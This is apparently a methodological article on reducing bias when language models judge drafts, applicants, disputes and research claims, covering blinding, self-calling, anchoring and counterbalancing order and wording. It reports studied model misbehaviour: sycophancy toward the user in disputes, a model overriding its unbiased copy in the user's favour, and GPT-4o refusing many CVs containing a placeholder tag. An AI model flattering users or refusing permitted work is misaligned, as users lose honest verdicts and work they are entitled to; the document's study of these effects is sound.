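An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a blinded model is evenly split on a loan, so its logit difference is 0. When race is included, the difference is +1 for a Black applicant and −1 for a white one. When the model is told to ignore race, the difference is +3 for both. The gap between the applicants is gone, but the probability of "yes" is now 95% instead of the blinded model's 50%. Qwen's answers similarly moved towards "yes" under all three instructions, as did GPT-4.1's when it was told to ignore race and gender.

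An instruction to ignore a cue might therefore be good enough for comparing two candidates, if it shifts both by the same amount, but not for deciding whether one draft is ready to send. The shifts can also differ between candidates, which makes the comparison unreliable too. In the scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 normally favoured men by 0.67 logits, but it favoured women by 1.95 logits when told to decide as if it didn't know the applicant's race and gender.

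The instructions also added text about discrimination, and a model might react to that text regardless of the applicant's race or gender. A blinded prompt with the same instructions would have controlled for this, but Christian and Mazor describe only one set of blinded answers, without instructions. Their figures therefore can't distinguish a failure to ignore race and gender from a general reaction to the instructions, and they don't show how many decisions changed. For a user who wants the blinded verdict, though, the cause of the error matters less than the fact that the instructions didn't produce that verdict.

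### Disputes between "me" and "them"

Christian and Mazor ran a second experiment on 60 disputes, such as roommates disagreeing about when to wash the dishes. They wrote an account for each party from a single set of facts and put both accounts in every prompt. Only the order of the accounts and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. This is a cleaner test of favouring the user than their experiment with Reddit posts, in which the models saw one party's account at a time.

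Swapping the labels moved the verdict towards the user by 16.10 logits for Qwen and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. In a dispute that GPT-4.1 would otherwise find evenly balanced, a swing of 9.34 gives the user's side a probability of about 99%, whichever side that is. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 favoured the user on average, but leaned against the user in a minority of disputes.

Instructions barely helped with Qwen, whose swing stayed above 11 logits with every instruction. GPT-4.1's swing fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits when the user asked it to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know.

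A third instruction told the model not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favour "just because I'm the one asking". GPT-4.1 then swung 5.94 logits the other way. In the same evenly balanced dispute, the user's side would have a probability of about 5%. Someone who adds this instruction and then loses the argument may mistake the instruction's effect for an honest verdict.

A similar instruction reduced sycophancy in Dubois and colleagues' experiment, but their scale started at zero, so it couldn't measure a bias against the user.

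The blinded version of these prompts called the parties "Person D" and "Person Q", with the letters chosen at random. A user who can get a written account from the other party can label both parties the same way.

### Asking a fresh copy

If a model can't ignore information in its context, it could send the question to a copy of itself that never received that information. Christian and Mazor call this *self-calling*. They gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a new instance of the same model and returns the answer. A model given an applicant's race can write a redacted prompt, submit it through the tool and pass on the reply. If the redaction is complete, race can't affect that reply.

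Left to themselves, the models hardly used the tool. In the decisions about people, the share of prompts that led to a self-call depended on the instruction:

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% |
| Do not discriminate | 1% | 0% |
| Ignore race and gender | 30% | 24% |
| Decide as if you didn't know | 8% | 35% |

The models' redactions were often poor. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but it left "he" or "she" in 33% of its calls when told to ignore race and gender, and in 18% when told to decide as if it didn't know them. Qwen left gendered pronouns in 78% and 65% of its calls, respectively, and sometimes named the race or gender as well. Some calls described the person but omitted the question, as if the copy could read the rest of the conversation.

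In the disputes, Qwen almost never called a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 did so for roughly 20% to 70% of prompts, most often when it had no special instruction, but both models' calls often left out information the copy needed.

Christian and Mazor therefore did the redaction themselves and showed each model what its blinded copy had answered. In the decisions about people, both models usually adopted that answer. Their verdicts were closer to the blinded ones than with no intervention, and showed no significant bias towards any group.

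In the disputes, GPT-4.1 followed its blinded copy in 83% of cases when the copy sided with the user, but in only 76% when it sided with the other party. The paper's figures for Qwen contradict one another, so they can't confirm the pattern. Christian and Mazor describe overriding the copy in the user's favor as knowing sycophancy, since the model had seen an unbiased answer. But it had also seen the labels "my side" and "their side", which may have affected the final answer as before, without any intention to favor the user.

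The user can avoid the problem by treating the copy's answer as the verdict. This takes only an ordinary blinded prompt in a new conversation, checked for leftover pronouns. The method that scored 3.81 and 7.25 in the first table was to ask for the redaction and the verdict in one conversation.

### Earlier scores left in the prompt

Cues can also build up during an assessment. If a user gets a 6 for a draft, revises it and asks for a new score in the same conversation, the model can still see the 6.

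*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tested the effect of an earlier score. Anchoring occurs when a number seen beforehand pulls a later estimate towards it. Eight models scored 20 texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were five summaries, five code reviews, five pieces of creative writing and five factual answers.

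Some prompts contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. Others also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text. They made 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 produced a usable score.

| Model | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
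|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 (could be chance) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 (could be chance) | +4.2 (could be chance) |

The average drop was about 0.3 points for creative writing, factual answers and summaries, but only 0.05 for code reviews.

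These effects come from the whole block of added information, since the attempt number could also make the text seem weak. Just calling the text a revision generally had a smaller effect. All the earlier scores were failing, so the experiment didn't test whether an earlier 5 would raise the next score.

It is also unclear how much the size of the earlier score matters. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing nearly the same score whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, but its score for one summary rose by about 0.27 for every extra point in the earlier score.

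A model that takes an earlier score into account may be acting reasonably, because a real reviewer's score is some evidence of quality, and nobody told these models that the scores were random. But a second assessment is usually meant to be independent. If the second score partly repeats the first, agreement between them is weaker evidence that the scores are right than it seems.

Kapetanovic and colleagues found the same problem in data from a company that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. Humans had sorted 441 messages into three categories, and an older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors when the prompt left out the older model's label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. When the researchers supplied a false label for the other 219 messages, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

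### A warning to disregard the score

The same team tested two additions to the prompt. One was a warning to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision details, and the other an instruction to analyse the text step by step against each criterion. This table gives GPT-4.1's average scores for one summary:

| Added instruction | Without an earlier score | With an earlier score | Difference |
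|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Disregard the earlier score | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |
| Analyse step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |

When the prompt included an earlier score, the warning to disregard it raised GPT-4.1's average score from 3.82 to 4.04, about halfway back to the original 4.25. But the warning raised scores by about as much when the prompt had no earlier score, so it raised scores generally without reducing the earlier score's influence.

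The warning worked better on the company's messages. When warned, GPT-4.1 was 74.4% accurate on the 219 messages that the older model had classified correctly, whether or not it saw a false label. Of the 222 that the older model had misclassified, GPT-4.1 corrected 29.7% without the wrong label and 22.5% with it. The label therefore prevented about a quarter of the corrections, compared with nearly half when there was no warning.

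These results show that the same warning can work on one task and fail on another with the same model, but one summary and one company's messages are too little evidence to explain why.

### Reviewing a revised draft

For a user who wants a fresh score after revising a draft, the safest procedure is:

1. Start a new conversation with memory off, and use the same question and scale as before.
2. Paste in the revised draft without the earlier score or comments. Leave out version numbers, tracked changes and remarks like "I've fixed the introduction".
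3. Score the old draft again in separate new conversations, running both versions several times.
4. Compare the two averages to see whether the revision helped.

The original 6 isn't a good enough baseline, because it came from a single run, possibly on an older version of the model.

The user may also want to know whether the revision fixed a particular problem. That question belongs in a separate conversation, where the user can ask it without including the old score or the old review, for example, "Does the report give a source for its cost estimate?"

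A fresh conversation makes the verdict more independent but doesn't necessarily make the model better at finding mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. On a measure that combines finding real errors with avoiding false alarms, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the session that had produced the material. The difference could be due to chance, and Song couldn't fully verify the records behind it.

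### Where instructions have helped

Christian and Mazor tested only two models, neither of them recent. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compared removing the cue with telling the model to ignore it on five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models scored 60 Japanese-format CVs from 1 to 10, and each CV appeared under 12 male and 12 female names.

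Female names raised the score by 0.16 points on average. When the prompt told the models to disregard the name and gender completely, the gap was 0.14, a reduction that could easily be chance. Replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly the whole effect, which was inevitable because it made the male and female versions of the prompt identical.

The main advantage of removing a cue is the guarantee that it can't affect the model, because the model never sees it. An instruction to ignore the cue gives the same guarantee only if it works every time, on every model.

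Removing a cue can also lead a model to refuse the task. The placeholder was a tag in capital letters that marked a private person, and GPT-4o refused to assess 42% of the CVs that contained it. An ordinary label like "Candidate A" might have caused fewer refusals, but Hoffstedde and colleagues didn't try one. They also tried only one wording of the instruction to ignore the cue, so another may work better. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two wordings in another hiring experiment, and neither consistently reduced bias.

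Some instructions to ignore a cue have worked in simple tests but failed in more realistic ones. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four anti-bias instructions on simple hiring prompts and found almost no racial or gender bias. Then they added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates over white ones by 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates.

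Asking the models to reason before deciding eliminated this gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An instruction that works in a test with a short prompt may therefore fail once the user adds a job description or a page of background.

Karvonen and Marks had more success with removal inside the model. They located the patterns of internal activity that track race and gender and set them to a neutral value, which kept the bias below 2.5 points in every setting. People using a commercial chatbot can't do this because it requires access to the model's internals.

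The strength of the wording can matter too. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to pick the best of ten papers for a research question. They then swapped details such as journals, citation counts and affiliations between the more and less prestigious papers, leaving titles and abstracts unchanged.

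| Instruction | Picks that changed after the swap | Explanations that mentioned prestige |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Mild: judge only the technical contribution and disregard fame | 41.9% | 13.4% |
| Strong: ignore all signs of prestige and judge only the abstract | 31.4% | 7.6% |

The strong instruction helped all eight models. The mild one seemed to make the three most capable ones, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, worse. Taken together, these three changed their picks 3.9 percentage points more often with the mild instruction than without it, although the increase for any one of them could be due to chance.

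Even with the strong instruction, nearly a third of the picks changed. Some of that is ordinary variation, because Jinadu and colleagues compared single runs at the models' default settings. But in another test, where one middling paper got inflated credentials, the instruction only lowered the share of changed picks from 21.8% to 21.0%.

Under the strong instruction, mentions of prestige in the model's explanations (last column of the table) fell by three-quarters, while the changed picks fell by less than a third. Anyone who checked the instruction by reading the explanations would therefore overestimate how well it worked.

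*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for instructions. Three models chose between a right and a wrong answer to each of 500 factual questions, and the wrong answer came with invented citations and academic jargon. Warning the models about the bias these can cause raised accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 71.2% to 82.8% for gpt-oss-120b, and from 51.0% to 74.8% for Gemma 4.

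These gains are large, but the test favored the warning because the citations always accompanied the wrong answer. A model that had learned to reject any answer with a citation would also have scored well. A fairer test would attach real citations to some of the right answers. Yin and colleagues also didn't try deleting the citations, so their experiment can't show whether the warning worked as well as deletion.

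Warnings about other biases did much less. A warning about neat formatting slightly lowered the accuracy of all three models.

### When the cue has to stay

Some cues, such as length, are hard to remove because they are part of the text. In those cases, an instruction may be worth trying. Yin and colleagues had each model choose an answer, check its choice for a bias towards longer answers, and then choose again. Gemma 4's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 91.6%, while a warning given beforehand slightly lowered it.

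In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models penalised grammar, spelling and informal language even though they were instructed not to, with effects from medium to very large. A user who cares only about the argument could correct the spelling and grammar before the assessment. This removes part of the cue, as long as the corrections don't also improve the reasoning.

Editing the prompt can't remove what a model already knows. Someone might instead ask the model to ignore that knowledge, for example by judging a 2022 forecast "using only what people knew at the time". *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of request with nine models and 477 forecasting questions. Some of the events happened before the models' training data ended, and others happened afterwards, so the models couldn't know how those turned out.

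Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap in accuracy between the two sets of questions. Models trained for extended reasoning had larger gaps than other models, although almost none of their written reasoning mentioned anything from after that date. The later questions may also have been harder, but difficulty can't explain the whole gap. On one set of questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the period, did much better than GPT-5.1, whose data didn't, while the two did about equally well on questions whose answers neither could have known.

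Before relying on an instruction to ignore a cue, a user can test it on similar items from which the cue can be removed. The user runs both the blinded and the open prompt, with and without the instruction. The instruction has worked if the open prompt with the instruction gives nearly the same verdicts as the blinded prompt without it. Comparing the two blinded prompts shows whether the instruction alone makes the model more generous or harsher, as the warning did with GPT-4.1's scores for the summary.

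## Counterbalancing wording, order and sides

Some features of a prompt can't be deleted. Every question has a wording, and when a user asks a model to compare two drafts, one of them has to come first. *Counterbalancing* means running the prompt with every version of such a feature and combining the results, so that the feature's influence cancels out.

### Swapping the order

To compare two drafts, the user runs the prompt in two separate conversations, once with draft A first and once with draft B first. Labels such as "Text 1" and "Text 2" should stay in the same positions when the drafts swap, so that any effect of the labels also cancels out.

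*The Format is the Filter* (2026) gives the arithmetic for ratings. Suppose the model answers on a scale from −2 (the second text is much better) to +2 (the first is much better). A preference for a draft changes sign when the drafts swap places, while a lean towards a position doesn't:

preference for A = (rating with A first − rating with B first) ÷ 2

lean towards first place = (rating with A first + rating with B first) ÷ 2

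If the ratings are +2 with A first and +1 with B first, the preference for A is 0.5 and the bias towards the first draft is 1.5. The model preferred whichever draft came first, but it preferred A by more. These estimates are less reliable near the ends of the scale, because the model can't answer higher than +2.

The order of answers affects recent models much less. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the answers in 439 pairs and subtracted the verdict changes that occurred when they repeated a prompt unchanged. Swapping changed 37 in 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The researchers also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. All eight had a position bias,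 although every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order.

Slightly older models can still strongly favour one position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), order changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons of summaries. It picked whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary there, but Yagubyan found that it favoured the first answer on 72% of questions. GPT-4o-mini had written the answers counted as first, so self-preference may explain part of that result. Swapping the order works even if the user doesn't know which position the model favours.

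Order can affect the score even when a model judges a single text, if the prompt lists the possible scores with a description of each. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with a list of five scores in different orders. When scoring summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the score listed last 31% of the time and the one listed first 12% of the time. Without position bias, both figures would be 20%. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria, their order also affected the scores.

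### A claim and its negation

The *polarity* of a question is whether it puts a claim as stated or as its negation. Let f(p) be the probability a model gives to a claim p, and f(not p) the probability it gives to the negation in a separate conversation. Exactly one of the two is true, so a coherent model's answers satisfy:

f(p) + f(not p) = 1

Suppose a model gives 0.80 to "the new timetable reduced delays" and 0.45 to "the new timetable did not reduce delays". The sum is 1.25, an excess of 0.25. The second answer implies a probability of 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 for the original claim, and the balanced estimate is halfway between the two:

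balanced estimate = (f(p) + 1 − f(not p)) ÷ 2 = (0.80 + 1 − 0.45) ÷ 2 = 0.675

This cancels a constant tendency to answer yes. If that tendency adds 0.125 to every answer, the model would otherwise have given 0.675 to the claim and 0.325 to its negation, which add up to 1.

Averaging a model's probability for a claim with one minus its probability for the negation doesn't cancel a bias that depends on the claim. A model might inflate only claims that sound like good news, giving 0.80 to such a claim and 0.45 to its negation. Without the bias it would have given 0.55 and 0.45, so the average of 0.675 is 0.125 too high. Checking whether the two probabilities sum to 1 doesn't reliably detect such a bias either. A model that gives 0.80 and 0.20 passes the check, but both answers are off by 0.20 if the evidence supports only 0.60 for the claim.

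Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, found that the excess varies with the claim. They tested Qwen3-4B on 48 real claims and their negations, along with invented opinions from other people. The average excess was 0.35 for claims that fact-checkers had rated as supported and 0.02 for those rated as refuted, so subtracting the same correction from every answer would be a mistake. The balanced estimate uses each claim's own excess but splits it equally between the two answers, and there is no way to tell from the answers whether an equal split is right.

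Imel and Qi show that the balanced estimate's squared error is always lower than the average squared error of the two wordings, by a quarter of the square of the excess. If the timetable did reduce delays, the squared error is 0.040 for the estimate of 0.80 and 0.203 for the estimate of 0.55, an average of 0.121. The balanced estimate's squared error is 0.106. The original wording alone would have been more accurate still, but the negated wording would have been the better one if the timetable had failed, and a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which to trust.

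The user should also collect both answers in the same way. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on 480 pairs of statements and negations, where the two probabilities in each pair should add up to 1. On average, they added up to 0.74 when measured from the probabilities behind the model's first word, and to 1.05 when taken from the probabilities it stated in its replies. The model therefore leaned towards "no" by the first measure and slightly towards "yes" by the second.

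People tend to agree with whatever a survey asks them, but models don't reliably do the same. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models mostly leaned towards "no", and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

The arithmetic works only if the second statement is a true negation of the first. "The timetable increased delays" is not one, because the timetable may have had no effect. If only two outcomes are possible, the user can describe each without "not", as in "the token is red" and "the token is blue". In Imel and Qi's tests, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B gave more coherent answers with this wording than with "not", but Gemma 3 4B gave less coherent ones.

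### How far wording moves verdicts

Turning an assertion into a question hides the user's opinion, but the question may still name a possible answer. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, measured how much this matters. They wrote 54,756 questions about 756 cases in law, finance, medicine and household robotics. For example, a question about a small-claims dispute might be "Is this a courts question?" or "Is this a consumer question?" Nine open models, from Phi-3 3.8B to Llama 3.1 70B, answered the questions in the first three fields. This table gives the range of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions:

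| The question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Names no answer | 55–62% |
| Names the right answer | 67–90% |
| Names a wrong answer | 28–61% |

The paper's headline range for the last row is narrower (48–62%) because it includes questions with a misleading reason attached. In Kim and colleagues' legal example, such a question still names the right category, which may be why these questions were less harmful.

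The models did worse on yes-or-no questions. No model correctly answered all of the roughly 60 versions of any case. That is a very strict test, but average accuracy was also only 52–61%. Always saying "yes" would have scored 50%, because the plain and negated versions had opposite right answers. The models had to answer immediately, without reasoning, and the experiment included no closed models. When there are several possible answers, the user can avoid the problem by listing them all in the question and varying their order.

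Negation can also change moral advice. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, each with a proposal such as "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". The models agreed or disagreed 30 times with each version. The balanced figures below come from applying the polarity arithmetic to the published rates:

| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Balanced support for the action |
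|---|---|---|---|
| 4 small open models | 24% | 23% | 50.5% |
| 8 US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 29.5% |
| 4 Chinese commercial models | 37% | 79% | 29% |

The Chinese models seem 12 points more willing than the US ones to support the actions if only the "should" wording is used, and 13 points less willing if only "should not" is used. The two groups' balanced figures are almost the same. The small models rejected about three-quarters of the proposals under either wording, so their answers give almost no information about the actions, and their balanced figure of about 50% doesn't show that they found the dilemmas evenly matched.

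The paper's most striking figure is that small models endorsed the action up to 100% of the time, but it comes from a more complicated sentence ("He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store"), which changes more than polarity. Also, "should" and "should not" aren't exact opposites, since an act can be permissible without being required. This hardly mattered in practice, because human coders found only 1 of 198 replies that called the act permissible but not required.

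More seriously, the models sometimes gave the opposite answer to the one their reasoning supported. On the robbery, the US models agreed with "should" 40% of the time and with "should not" only 2% of the time, which gives 69% balanced support for robbing the store. But when the coders read 102 replies counted as endorsements across all the dilemmas, they found that 39 weren't, including 25 whose reasoning opposed the action. A model that writes "disagree" and then explains why robbery is wrong has probably mishandled the "not" in "should not". Averaging the two wordings can't correct this error, so it would be safer to ask the model to choose between "rob the store" and "leave without robbing it".

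Balancing can also make a biased model look fair. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) asked eight small open models the same questions with positive and negative wordings. In one test of decisions such as whether to grant a request, Gemma 3 12B favoured non-binary people over men by 0.215 logits with positive wording and favoured men by 0.247 with negative wording. The average is close to zero, but either wording alone produces biased decisions. An audit should therefore report the result for each wording as well as the average.

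Lim and colleagues also tested a correction that takes four model calls. The model answers the question, rewrites the question with the opposite wording, drafts a guideline for treating both fairly, and then revises its answer. In a test of social stereotypes, this reduced the gap between wordings by 92%. But the right answer in that test was always "unknown", so a model that had only become more cautious would also have improved.

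Small changes in wording can also change a model's verdict. Yagubyan compared two prompt templates. Both asked for an impartial choice between two answers, but one also gave step-by-step instructions. Across two models and ten questions each, changing the template reversed 5 of the 20 majority verdicts. Each majority came from 20 runs, so chance alone would probably have reversed only about one.

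### Which side's arguments the model sees

A user who asks about a disputed claim often supplies only one side's case. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, tested the effect on 62 political propositions. GPT-4 wrote one argument for and one against each proposition, and four models gave their opinion from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) with no argument, with the supporting one, or with the opposing one. The last column is the midpoint of the two one-sided averages:

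| Model | No argument | Supporting | Opposing | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | −0.38 | +0.39 | −1.04 | −0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.39 | +0.35 | −0.53 | −0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.31 | +0.57 | +0.07 | +0.32 |
| Mistral | −0.28 | +0.79 | −0.58 | +0.11 |

All four models agreed more after a supporting argument than after an opposing one. Kaur interprets this as a tendency to sycophancy, but a model that responds to real reasons in an argument isn't necessarily flattering anyone. It is still a problem for the user, because the verdict depends on which reasons they happened to supply.

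Averaging the two one-sided verdicts doesn't recover the original opinion either. The average is close to the no-argument score only for Command R. Llama 3.2 moved towards agreement when given an argument against the proposition, perhaps because any extra text about a claim made it more likely to agree.

It is better to put both cases in the same prompt, as Christian and Mazor did with their disputes, so that the model can weigh the reasons against each other. Their order should then be swapped. The two cases should have the same format, a similar length limit and neutral labels. Ideally, each case comes from someone who holds that view, because a user who writes both may write a weak case for the side they disagree with. If one side has less evidence, its case shouldn't be padded to make the two look equal.

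### Averaging or discarding

When two versions give opposite verdicts, the user can combine them or throw both out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording a tie. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picks the winner at random, which is fair over hundreds of comparisons, but someone comparing a single pair of drafts could mistake the random pick for a judgment.

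Discarding inconsistent verdicts can remove most of the data. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) sampled 1,120 pairs of answers and found that swapping their order gave inconsistent verdicts for 25.3% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% with Qwen3-4B and 76.2% with Llama 3 8B.

Discarding reversed verdicts also mostly removes close calls, so the pairs that remain are unusually easy. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests of typed decision models, irrelevant changes to the prompt reversed 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9.

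Suppose a model compares 100 pairs of drafts, seeing each pair in both orders. It picks the same draft both times for 70 pairs and is right about 64 of them. For the other 30, it picks whichever draft comes second. Discarding those 30 pairs gives an accuracy of 64 out of 70, or 91%. But if the model had to judge all 100 pairs in random order, it would get about 15 of the 30 right by luck, for an accuracy of 79%. The 91% applies only to the pairs that were kept and is little guide to how the model will do on another close pair.

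Discarding claims when the model says "yes" to both the claim and its negation removes uncertain claims. If a constant tendency adds 0.125 to every answer, a claim whose balanced estimate is between 0.375 and 0.625 gets more than 0.5 under both wordings and is discarded. The remaining claims look more clear-cut than the full set, and a count of the uncertain ones would be too low.

Averaging keeps every item and is the better default for scores and probabilities. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, averaging the probabilities from both orders removed the typed decision models' position bias and changed their accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points, but required twice as many model calls. Averaging is less useful when each order yields only a single choice, because opposite choices produce a tie. The user then needs more runs or a verdict on a finer scale.

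Discarding makes sense when the user only wants a set of clear cases, for example to find drafts that are safe to reject without a human reader. The report should then include the number and kind of discarded items.

### When to report "no stable verdict"

An average can also hide the fact that the model never settled on an answer. Suppose a user runs each order of two drafts ten times and counts how often the model picks draft A:

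| A first | B first | Total for A | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 95% | A is better |
| 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 70% | No stable verdict, leaning towards A |
| 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% | No stable verdict, because order decides |
| 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 55% | No stable verdict, because repeated runs disagree |

The table marks a verdict as uncertain when more than 20% of runs differ from the majority, as Yagubyan suggests. This threshold is only a convention, so the user should choose one before seeing any results.

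More runs won't help in the third row, since they would only confirm that the model picks whichever draft comes first. They may help in the fourth row. For the less consistent half of Yagubyan's questions, the majority result from 15 runs matched the majority result from 50 runs about 90% of the time.

"No stable verdict" is also different from a tie. A tie means the model judged the drafts equally good, which it can report only if the prompt offers that option. A model that confidently picks A and then confidently picks B hasn't judged the drafts equal.

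When the answers are probabilities, a difference between versions matters only if they fall on opposite sides of the point where the user would act differently. In the timetable example, the two wordings imply probabilities of 0.80 and 0.55. Both make the claim more likely true than false, so that verdict is stable. But if the user would keep the timetable only at 0.70 or above, they would keep it at 0.80 and drop it at 0.55. In that case, the user should report both figures and no verdict.

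Elkins and Chun recommend a similar check, in which a system runs both versions of a question and flags any disagreement between the answers before giving advice. They say its benefit is untested.

### Counting the calls

Each added factor multiplies the number of prompts. Two orders, two polarities and two wordings make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 prompts. Running each prompt ten times would take 80 calls per item, and also reversing the order of the answer options would double that to 160.

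The user can get most of the benefit more cheaply by spreading the runs over different versions. With three features, four prompts are enough to use every setting equally often:

| Prompt | Argument shown first | Claim | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For | As stated | A |
| 2 | For | Negated | B |
| 3 | Against | As stated | B |
| 4 | Against | Negated | A |

Across the four prompts, each setting appears twice, and each pair of settings appears together once. Running each prompt three times takes 12 calls, two more than the ten a single prompt would need. Before averaging, the user has to convert every answer to a probability for the original claim, so that 0.30 for the negated claim becomes 0.70. The user would need all eight prompts to tell whether order matters more for one polarity than for the other.

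Longer lists require a sample of the possible orders, since even five texts have 120. Repeatedly moving the first text to the end gives five orders in which each text occupies each position once, and doing the same with the reversed list gives five more. Xu and colleagues used this scheme for their lists of scores and found that ten orders drawn at random did about as well. Where averaging across orders improved agreement with human ratings, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten, and five gave about 85%. The improvement came mainly in models with a strong position bias, so a user whose model hardly reacts to order gains little from adding more orders.

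If only two versions of a yes-or-no question can be used, one should ask about a statement and the other about its opposite. In Imel and Qi's tests, the mismatch between a statement and its opposite was two to ten times as large as the change from rephrasing a statement without altering its meaning.

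## Assessing research hypotheses and findings

Researchers usually hope that their hypothesis is true, and they have often written up a finding to persuade reviewers before they ask a model about it. Deleting their name and opinion from the prompt doesn't remove the persuasive wording from the write-up. If the model also runs the analysis, the researcher's hopes can affect the result it then assesses.

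| What the model gets | Blinding step | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|
| A written-up result | Restate it without interpretive language | Tested on medical abstracts |
| A dataset to analyse | Leave out the result the researcher expects | Tested, with conflicting results |
| A dataset to analyse | Mask the group labels until the analysis is fixed | Borrowed from physics |
| A mathematical statement | Ask the model to "prove or refute" it | Only a similar instruction tested |

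### Spin in medical abstracts

*Spin* means describing a result more favourably than the evidence supports. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that spin appears in about 60% of abstracts for trials whose main result was not statistically significant. The paper tests the effect of spin on 22 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The models read 30 abstracts from an earlier experiment on human experts, along with rewritten versions. Each original abstract described a cancer trial in which the new treatment had no significant effect on any main outcome, but made the treatment sound beneficial. The earlier researchers had rewritten each abstract without this spin, at nearly the same length, and had replaced the treatments' names with "treatment A" and "comparator B" in both versions. The models rated how likely treatment A was to benefit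 patients on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Who rated the abstracts | Extra points for the version with spin |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.71 |
| Models, with no mention of spin | 3.38 |
| Models, given their own earlier judgement of whether the abstract had spin | 2.59 |
| Models, told correctly whether it had spin | 1.94 |
| Models, asked to look for spin and then rate | 1.14 |

The models could often recognise spin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97% of the abstracts when asked whether they contained it, and the average for all models was 67%. But even the models that were good at spotting spin were swayed by it more than the experts were.

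Tone accounts for only part of the 3.38 points. In one pair of abstracts about a screening method, the version with spin reported a significant improvement among women with mildly abnormal test results, while the rewritten version reported no significant difference among all women. GPT-4o Mini gave the first a 7 and the second a 3. Part of that gap is a reasonable response to different evidence, although across the whole set the experts' average ratings of the two versions differed far less than the models' did. Deleting only phrases like "clinically meaningful" would have left the favorable subgroup result in the abstract.

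The rewritten abstracts also kept a conclusion, usually that treatment A "was not more effective", so the experiment compared a favourable conclusion with an unfavourable one. A blinded prompt should omit the conclusion. For one of the trials, it might read: "In a randomised trial of 400 patients, the median time until the cancer progressed was 5.4 months with treatment A and 3.4 months with treatment B (hazard ratio 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14). This was the main outcome. What do these results show about A compared with B?" The numbers should come from the full paper, because the abstract may omit the main outcome.

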